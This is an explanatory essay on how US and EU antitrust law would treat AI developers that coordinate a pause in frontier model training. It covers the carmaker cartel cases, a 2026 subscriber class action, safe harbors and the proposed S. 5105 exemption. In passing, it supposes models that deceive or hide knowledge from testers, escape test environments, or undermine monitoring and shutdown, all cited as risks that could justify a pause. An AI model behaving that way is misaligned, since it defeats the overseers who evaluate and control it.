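In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in a federal court in Los Angeles, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. The government alleged that this agreement, which could have spread good ideas faster, was part of a conspiracy dating back to 1953 to avoid competing on the technology and to delay fitting it to cars.

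If no carmaker adopted pollution controls first, none had to spend money on equipment that most buyers weren't asking for, and regulators couldn't point to one company's success as proof that the others could do better. The delay also depended on outside companies not offering the equipment. In 1964 California approved exhaust controls made by independent suppliers. That approval triggered a requirement for 1966 cars, which the carmakers met with their own systems. Foreign rivals or developers of open-weight models could disrupt an AI pause in much the same way.

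The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and made them license patents to others. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether the agreement was illegal or whether the per se rule would have applied. The case is good evidence that the government will treat an agreement on the timing of research as an antitrust problem, but we can infer little from it about what a court would decide.

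The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union (EU), went further in July 2021. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can pollute less, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed the technology at regular meetings. The Commission found that they had coordinated their tank sizes, the driving distance between refills and the average AdBlue use they expected. Each company learned that its rivals wouldn't try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

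The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, or €875 million altogether. All three companies admitted taking part. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. Companies that coordinate on technology in future can't expect the same discount.

Unlike the carmakers, who agreed to do less for public health, AI developers in a pause would be agreeing to do more for public safety. That moral difference is important, and it would help the developers in any court willing to weigh benefits. But the Commission objected partly because the carmakers' meetings removed each company's uncertainty about what its rivals would do, and verification in a pause is meant to remove the same uncertainty.

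The Commission told the carmakers that some of what they had discussed was allowed, such as standardizing the filler neck of the AdBlue tank. Developers could probably agree on the format of a safety test with similarly little legal risk. An agreement limiting how well their models perform on the test would be much riskier.

Daimler avoided its entire fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. The Justice Department has a similar leniency program for the first company to confess to a criminal cartel. A developer that regretted joining an illegal pause could therefore report it, resume training and leave its rivals to face the government. In the two-firm model, this raises T, the payoff from continuing while the rival stops, which the developers need to be low for the pause to hold.

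An American developer that sells in Europe has to consider EU law even if the US government approves a pause. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers looser coordination, such as exchanging plans, that might not count as an agreement in the United States. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A shared safety test could meet those conditions more easily than a complete stop. The EU's highest court has sometimes allowed restrictions that serve another public interest, but in its 2023 *European Superleague* ruling it refused to do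 so for agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

### The legal risk of each way to pause

Felstead applies US law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A voluntary pause, the version that gives rivals the least assurance, carries little legal risk as long as each developer decides alone. Public pressure doesn't turn separate decisions into an agreement.

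A contract to pause carries the most risk because the developers would promise in writing to curtail research and the supply of models, which a court could easily treat as a naked restraint on output. The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the New York statement called for in September would probably be such a contract if the companies negotiated it without a law to protect them.

Developers have a better legal argument if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor. An arrangement run by an independent auditor using objective tests looks less like a cartel, and Felstead thinks there could be a plausible case for applying the rule of reason. But developers would still be stopping because a rival's model had failed. Separate contracts don't solve this, since the Texas cinema manager also dealt with each distributor separately. The developers might have a stronger case if the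 auditor could halt only the model that failed, but then they wouldn't all stop at once.

Felstead sees no antitrust violation when a law requires the pause. A mandatory pause would therefore give developers assurance that their rivals will comply, as a private contract would, but without the contract's legal risk.

Felstead also examines the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to help. If the rival agreed, two leading developers would be combining their work and ending their competition, which could violate Section 1, depending on details that OpenAI has never given.

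Seemingly minor details of a pause agreement could also increase its legal risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a restrained outcome in which the leader waits for the follower to catch up. If two real companies wrote that into a contract, they would be deciding each other's position in the market. Felstead warns that it could be illegal per se for developers to agree to specialize, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, or to set a minimum price to fund safety research.

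Verifying a pause creates a separate antitrust problem, because rivals that exchange release dates, product plans or prices can find it easier to avoid competing, even without an explicit agreement. This is another reason to have an auditor report only whether each company has stopped. Embedded evaluators pose little antitrust risk if each company admits them independently. Holland & Knight point out that this step in Amodei's plan doesn't require competitors to coordinate.

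Even a developer with a good defense might decide not to rely on it. Felstead expects a company's general counsel to think about years of litigation, triple damages and follow-on class actions. If a pause made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less for three months, each customer would lose $6. Ten million customers would lose $60 million, and the tripled damages would be $180 million. Courts can make any one participant in an antitrust conspiracy pay the whole amount, so a company that joined reluctantly could end up paying for the others.

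### Why an order changes the answer

Companies that stop because a law tells them to aren't agreeing with one another. The Supreme Court made this point in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), after landlords argued that a city's rent controls were a form of price fixing. The city had imposed the same limits on every landlord, so there was no agreement for Section 1 to forbid. The same reasoning would apply to an industry-wide halt required by law. Felstead writes that compliance with a binding legal mandate is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors".

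The protection covers only what the law requires. If Congress ordered a six-month halt and the developers agreed among themselves to make it nine, the protection would not cover the last three months. It also would not cover them if they used meetings about the halt to discuss what they charge for existing models.

Informal approval from officials gives companies much weaker legal protection than an order does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials knew of the plan and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorized officials to grant any. The White House Accord provides for regular meetings between the AI companies. If they used one to agree on a limit to the speed of AI development, the president's presence wouldn't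 by itself make the agreement legal.

A state law can also fail to shield companies from antitrust liability if it leaves too much to them. California once required wine producers to set resale prices and wholesalers to follow them, but the state never checked whether the prices were reasonable. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to protect the arrangement. A state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the conduct. The Court applied the same principle in 2015 to a North Carolina dental board run mostly by practicing dentists, which had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth.

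These rulings matter because a state that orders a halt might want to let experts at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide when training could resume. The companies would be safer from antitrust claims if a state agency made that decision and could show that it had done so independently. Congress has more freedom because it can change the antitrust laws.

### Lobbying for a halt

Rivals may also campaign together for a law that would stop them all, under what lawyers call the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In the Noerr case (1961), railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. In the Pennington case (1965), large coal companies and a union lobbied for a minimum wage that smaller mines could hardly afford. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't forbid either effort, even if the purpose was to get rid of competitors.

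The doctrine protects the July statement to the extent that its signers were asking the US government to act. It would also protect Anthropic and OpenAI if they lobbied jointly for a mandatory halt, whether they feared a catastrophe or wanted to keep Meta and xAI behind them. Congress has reason to examine Amodei's proposals carefully if it suspects his motives, but those motives don't make it illegal for him to propose them.

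Lobbying loses its antitrust protection if companies restrain trade to pressure the government. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., had organized a boycott to get the city to pass a law raising their fees. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that this goal didn't protect the boycott, and the majority explained that seeking "favorable legislation" doesn't take an agreement outside the Sherman Act. The majority distinguished an earlier case in which railroads had lobbied for a law that would restrain trade, because the lawyers' boycott was itself the restraint. Developers may jointly ask Congress for a halt, but they would take the same risk as the lawyers if they agreed to stop releasing models until Congress passed one.

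The doctrine also doesn't protect a sham, such as a string of baseless legal filings that a company makes only to burden a rival, and it may not cover lobbying inside a private organization. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit had paid for new members to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. Many governments routinely turned the association's code into law, but the Court still held that the doctrine didn't protect the company. Developers who wrote a private safety standard that they expected Congress to adopt might not be protected either.

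### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, customers filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California over the calls for pacing, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The defendants include SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that contains xAI, but not Meta, whose chief executive hadn't endorsed the slowdown.

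The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, mostly on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the complaint treats the public replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as confirmation of the agreement. The plaintiffs argue that the coordination began earlier, citing the July statement that senior employees of several companies had signed. The harm they claim is that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable.

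The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They do object to competitors that "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is almost exactly what the Supreme Court told the engineers they couldn't do.

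The first of these allegations may be the hardest to prove. Amodei published a plan, and three executives said they liked it. That resembles the invitation in the Texas cinema case, but in that case the film distributors did what the letter asked. Altman's commitment to embedded evaluators isn't a promise to train more slowly, Musk doubted that research would slow, and Google kept releasing new models.

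The plaintiffs can point to Altman's remark about not waiting for an antitrust exemption. He was talking about safety measures that each company could take, but the plaintiffs may still use the remark to persuade a judge to let them see the executives' private messages. Evidence of a private deal on training would make their case much stronger.

The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement, rather than something else, made their subscriptions less valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons for slowing their training, and both kept selling their existing models.

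None of the four companies immediately commented on the lawsuit. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, a private procedure that many consumer contracts require instead of a lawsuit. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs urged the judge on 27 October to refuse. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's bid to split off. This procedural ruling didn't establish that the companies had agreed to anything, that an agreement would be illegal or that any subscriber had lost money.

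In November the same four companies and Meta faced a lawsuit with the opposite aim. A group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to block them from developing more advanced models, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports. The nonprofits accuse the companies of violating California's laws against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. If the nonprofits won, the developers could obey the court's order without conspiring. A settlement in which all five promised to pause would be riskier, because the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a lawsuit settlement can violate antitrust law.

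## Safe harbors and exemptions that would permit a coordinated pause

Congress can permit an agreement that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. An antitrust exemption, which the press and the companies often call a waiver, is a statute that takes defined conduct outside the antitrust laws. A safe harbor is a rule or official assurance that protects conduct within stated limits, and it may be much weaker than an exemption. For example, if the Justice Department promises not to sue, customers and states still can.

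Companies can already use several safe harbors and exemptions, and two senators proposed a new one in July 2026. Holland & Knight warns that the existing statutory safe harbors offer "only partial protection" to companies that agree to slow down together. None of them protects companies from liability under European competition law.

### Joint research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) makes it less risky for competitors to do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and a winning plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The venture doesn't need official approval, but the companies must notify the government to get the limit on damages.

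The NCRPA limits damages but doesn't prevent lawsuits. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers, it would reduce damages from $180 million to $60 million if the venture qualified. But a pause wouldn't qualify, because the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

The act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers could use it to study together why models deceive their testers. It wouldn't protect a promise to stop training in the meantime.

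Felstead suggests that Congress amend the NCRPA to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, would start the limits. That would suit Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test sets off the pause, better than Amodei's call to slow the general pace of progress whether or not a particular model fails a test.

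The NCRPA also works best for companies that have signed a formal contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these often won't help AI researchers, who may need to warn a counterpart at another company before hostile actors can exploit a flaw.

### Sharing information about cyber threats

In 2014 some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC responded that April with a joint policy statement saying that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

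The statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. It offers no similar assurance to companies that exchange prices, output figures or strategic plans. It also describes only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. A court may find their view persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but doesn't have to dismiss a customer's lawsuit because of it.

Congress went further than the 2014 statement when it passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under the act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. A customer's antitrust suit over such sharing should therefore fail, which the 2014 statement couldn't guarantee.

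The act was still in force in late November 2026, but only until 11 December. It was originally due to expire in September 2025 and had lapsed twice since then (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary measure was keeping its liability protections in place (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

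The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 on starting debate on its own defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Senator Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

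Even a permanent version of the act would do little for an AI pause. If one developer's agents broke into a company through an unknown software flaw, the developer could probably tell its rivals about the flaw under the act. The act would less clearly protect it if it told them that a model had hidden its biological knowledge from testers. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the current wording already covers relevant AI research, but he would prefer that Congress say so expressly. According to Just Security, the act doesn't cover the present set of AI risks. On either reading, the act protects only sharing and assistance, so it wouldn't cover a promise to stop training.

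### Advance assurance from the agencies

Companies can also ask the government about an agreement before they sign it. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, they describe what they plan to do, and the department tells them how it would apply the antitrust laws. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Neither process prevents customers or a state from suing.

Just Security points out the agencies often take months to reply. Developers that wanted to pause for six months because of a dangerous test result might not get an answer until after the pause was supposed to end. A review is more practical for a lasting arrangement, such as a shared auditor or a common set of tests, because the companies can request the review long before they need the answer.

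General guidance would spare companies from asking the antitrust agencies about each arrangement. In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

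On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance, and they took comments until 24 April. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a conference that "clear, stable guidance" was part of vigorous enforcement (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In April, he warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration and information sharing (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

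In his comment *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed broad safe harbors for joint research, shared infrastructure, safety standards and some information sharing. He worried that companies would abandon useful projects if they couldn't tell whether the government would later call them illegal.

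But Abbott would exclude naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers from the safe harbors, and a pact whose main purpose was to stop training would probably be excluded too. If the agencies adopted his comment in full, developers could write safety tests together with much less risk, but they would be hardly any closer to a joint pause.

By September the administration was considering a narrower step. Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, said it might update the cybersecurity guidance to address AI, according to *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026). An update could come faster than a new law; the agencies issued their cybersecurity statement 20 months before the 2015 act became law.

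### Voluntary agreements for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects competitors more strongly than the NCRPA, but only after the government has approved their agreement. The president, or an agency acting for him, must start the process. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes the remaining steps. The sponsoring agency consults the industry and holds meetings, which are public unless defense or confidentiality requires otherwise. The attorney general then consults the FTC chairman and decides whether the agreement is necessary for national defense. He can approve it only if nothing less restrictive would reasonably achieve the same goal.

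Section 708 gives a company that follows an approved agreement a defense against private and government antitrust claims, unless the company set out to violate the antitrust laws. The defense also covers steps companies take to develop the agreement. No court has published a decision on the limits of section 708, so developers would have little precedent to rely on.

President Trump has authorized this exemption twice in his second term. A determination of 11 June 2026 lets the Secretary of War set up agreements under which munitions makers can share supply chain information and coordinate production. The other authorization covers an agreement among nuclear fuel companies to expand capacity, from mining to reprocessing.

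Both agreements are meant to increase production, whereas a pause would use the same power to reduce it temporarily. The attorney general would have to find that this served national defense. He might accept a short delay meant to keep China from copying a new model, but a general slowdown would be harder to justify because the president believes that whoever wins AI wins. The attorney general would also have to consult Ferguson, who has publicly criticized the idea of an exemption.

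Section 708 is therefore of little use to developers as long as the administration opposes slowing down. If a serious accident changed the president's mind, though, he could use it without waiting for Congress.

### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would create an exemption specifically for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, five days before staff at the leading companies published their statement. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action on the Senate bill as of 29 July. In November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption.

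The bill's first exemption covers companies that share information or assistance about a listed risk. Its second covers agreements that reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. That wording would cover a cap on training runs and even a complete stop.

The bill would protect a pause only if the companies wanted to reduce one or more of these risks:

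- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer or the government to monitor, control or shut it down.
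- AI improves itself, or greatly helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to AI for one of those countries, or in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of those harms.

This list includes most of what Amodei fears, including recursive self-improvement. It leaves out unemployment, so developers couldn't use the bill to pause for the sake of workers.

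Before beginning a pause, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. "Safety research needs time to catch up" might be too vague a description of the risk. A notice that several companies' models had escaped their test environments would better meet the requirement.

The companies wouldn't need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply, so they could stop training the day after sending the notice. The bill would also keep the notice secret and let the government use it only to seek an injunction, a court order to end the pause.

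### How the bill would work in court

Subscribers could still sue over a pause. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so each company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" the bill requires. The bill defines this as no more than an insubstantial part of the action having another purpose. Under the usual civil standard, each company would have to show that its account is more likely true than not.

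The argument over motives could decide a case here. If an executive had written in an email that a pause would protect the company's market share before its stock market listing, the subscribers would use the email to argue that safety wasn't the exclusive purpose. The judge might decide that the remark was insubstantial, but only after the company had handed over its records and paid for much of a lawsuit.

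The exemption would apply to state as well as federal antitrust law, because the bill adopts the 2015 cybersecurity act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. This would give developers protection under state law that agency guidance can't, although states could still argue about which of their laws count as consistent.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause even if the companies had acted for the right reasons, but would have to show that the pause was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Because those risks include dangerous AI development by China, an administration opposed to slowing down could argue that a six-month American pause would help China catch up. The companies might answer that new American models would only give Chinese developers more to copy.

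If Congress passed the bill, companies could also enforce a pause against each other more easily. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so a developer today could break a promise to pause without owing damages. The exemption would let developers sign an enforceable contract with penalties. In the two-firm model, those penalties would raise F, the loss a violator suffers, but only for companies that had signed.

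Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a ban on superintelligent AI that would bind every developer by law, so it includes no role for an agreement among rivals.

### An example with four developers

Suppose four of the five main US frontier developers sign a pact with five clauses. They agree to share reports of safety incidents, test their models in the same way, limit the computing power of any training run for six months, delay new releases, and refuse to sell cloud computing to any developer that stays out. The table shows which route might protect each clause.

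| Clause | NCRPA | 2014 statement and 2015 act | Business review letter | Section 708 agreement | S. 5105, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Partly | Cyber threats only | Possible, but only from the Justice Department | Yes, if approved | Yes, for listed risks |
| Use common tests | Partly | Mostly no | Possible, but only from the Justice Department | Yes, if approved | Probably |
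| Cap training compute for six months | No | No | Unlikely | Only if national defense requires it | Yes, after notice |
| Delay releases | No | No | Unlikely | Only if national defense requires it | Yes, after notice |
| Penalize outsiders | No | No | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear, and risky |

"Partly" means that the companies would get the rule of reason and the limit on damages, but not immunity. The answer for common tests is "probably" because S. 5105 clearly protects companies that exchange tests but is less clear about a promise to use them.

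The four developers could start with the first two clauses under existing law, though with some legal risk. The cap and the delay, which would make the pact a pause, would need either the president's support or a new statute.

The penalty for outsiders is the hardest clause to defend because it is a boycott. S. 5105 expressly excludes boycotts from its exemption for sharing information, but not from its exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI. It also doesn't specify that companies may limit only their own AI. A lawyer could therefore argue that cutting off an outsider's computing power is a protected way of limiting AI development.

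A judge might well reject that argument, because a boycott also removes a competitor. The clause could even endanger the rest of the pact, since the subscribers could cite it as evidence that the companies weren't acting only for safety. The developers would be safer leaving it out, but then the fifth developer could keep training while the other four paused, and each of the four would have less reason to sign.

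### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express. Like the cigarette makers in 1969, he asked for legal protection before rivals restrained themselves together. But a waiver for conversations wouldn't allow the companies to cap their training runs, one of the limits his plan suggests. The request had apparently grown by October, when Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

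OpenAI didn't think it needed a waiver to talk with rivals about AI risks. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working on those risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he compared this to the way airlines have long helped one another with safety. His position doesn't contradict Amodei's on a joint slowdown, because airlines can share accident reports without agreeing to cut flights.

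Woodward said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. This casts some doubt on companies' claims that antitrust law explains their caution, though they may have preferred to go to Congress because the Justice Department can't protect them from private suits.

Two officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks the companies can legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

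They are probably right about incident reports and common tests. Their argument is much weaker for a pause, because the Supreme Court ruled in the engineers' case that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. Khan's product laws can punish a developer that sells something harmful, but the developer would still have no assurance that its rivals had stopped training. Kanter's claim has some support from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone, though only briefly.

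### The fear of a cartel

Ferguson made his "moat-digging" charge because the companies wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He said on 15 September that the two requests together set off "all of my alarm bells". He was giving his personal opinion, but he has influence over the outcome. He is also vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

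Developers don't need an antitrust exemption to obey a law, so Amodei could answer Ferguson by asking for an exemption that expires when the new rules take effect. That wouldn't remove the suspicion that his company would help write both the exemption and the rules.

Smaller companies have the same fear. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that the rules for such an important technology can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A startup has good reason to worry about a test that the largest companies designed around their own models and could easily afford.

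PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

The bill's supporters reply that small developers would benefit too. Just Security notes that the main industry group for sharing safety information, the Frontier Model Forum, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the startups are not members. S. 5105 would protect any of them, including a startup that can't afford a long legal review before it calls another company. But it wouldn't require the large companies to respond.

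### Whether legal doubt already deters cooperation

The best evidence that antitrust worries discourage cooperation between AI developers concerns the distillation of American models by foreign developers. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so they could learn a lot by sharing information, and they all have a commercial interest in stopping the copying. It is therefore hard to attribute their reluctance to a lack of interest in cooperating.

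In a 2024 analysis cited by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival developers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because of antitrust worries. They also had an obvious commercial reason to keep those models from a rival, so the example is weaker evidence that antitrust law limits cooperation.

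Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law to change. The Just Security article is by people who drafted a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. They admit that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. If so, an exemption would remove only one obstacle.

The bill's supporters also cite delays far more limited than an industry-wide pause. When Anthropic had a model with unusual cyber skills, it first gave access only to trusted partners, which should make the model harder to copy. But if three companies have similar models and one sells its model to everyone, Chinese developers can copy that one. A limited release would work only if all three companies agreed to it, and a court could treat their agreement as a restriction on output.

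Companies might also want to give the government more than the 30 days that Trump's executive order allows for its voluntary review before release. Suppose two developers would each accept 90 days, but only if the other did too, because neither wants to hold back a finished model for an extra 60 days while its rival sells one. Agreeing on 90 days would carry antitrust risk under current law, even though the government would benefit. Guidance could make a suit by the federal government less likely, but customers could still sue, claiming that they had lost two months of a better product.

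The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports the views of independent antitrust specialists on how the law should treat companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

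Another respondent objected that if agency guidance excused a loss of competition because it made people safer, the agencies would be weighing benefits that the engineers' case may forbid courts to consider. That respondent still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can withdraw it more easily when technology changes. This flexibility is a drawback for a developer considering a pause, since guidance that can be withdrawn gives little protection against a suit years later.

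### Limits on an exemption

An exemption for a pause would need limits to keep companies from using it as cover for a cartel. The proposals differ most on how closely the government should supervise the companies. Section 708 requires approval before companies act, while S. 5105 requires only a notice. Prior approval would reassure outsiders, but it could take too long after a dangerous test result. One compromise would let companies pause at once but require them to stop cooperating unless the government approved the agreement within, say, 30 days.

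Supervision also works better when outsiders can see the agreement. Felstead wants a transparent process, and the government ordinarily has to publish agreements under section 708, but S. 5105 would keep the companies' notices secret. Some secrecy is justified because a notice might describe how to make a model do something dangerous. The department could publish the length and terms of the pause and withhold the technical details.

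Time limits are another common proposal. Felstead would limit how long any protected restriction could last, so that companies couldn't turn a six-month pause into a permanent agreement not to compete. S. 5105 sets no maximum length for a pause and has no expiry date of its own.

The trouble with the 2015 cybersecurity act shows that Congress would have to be careful about setting an expiry date for an exemption. If the exemption lapsed four months into a six-month pause, each developer would risk lawsuits by continuing to cooperate. Each would also expect the others to leave, so the pause could collapse even though nobody had wanted to end it. Congress could prevent this by letting the exemption cover any pause that began before the expiry date until that pause was scheduled to end.

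Open membership would address part of Gomez's complaint. Any developer willing to accept the same tests and inspections could join, and the founders couldn't keep out a rival without a technical reason. Abbott would deny his safe harbors to groups that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based justification. S. 5105 has no comparable rule. Open membership could also make a pause more effective, since each developer that joined would stop training. But a small company might not be able to pay for the inspections, so the members or the government might have to cover the cost.

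The companies would also have to avoid coordinating prices. A pause would be a tempting time to raise subscription prices together, because they would all be selling finished models and none would be about to undercut the others with a better one. The ban on price-fixing in S. 5105, like its ban on boycotts, applies only to the exemption for sharing information. A court would probably still refuse to protect price-fixing during a pause, because fixing prices wouldn't reduce any of the listed risks, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the ban to both exemptions.

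Such a ban could be easier to follow if companies kept the staff who set prices out of the pause negotiations, and if an independent administrator collected each company's figures and passed on only combined results. Abbott recommends safeguards of this kind for sharing information about privacy and data. They would suit a pause too, as long as the administrator could still tell every member whether a particular company had broken the agreement.
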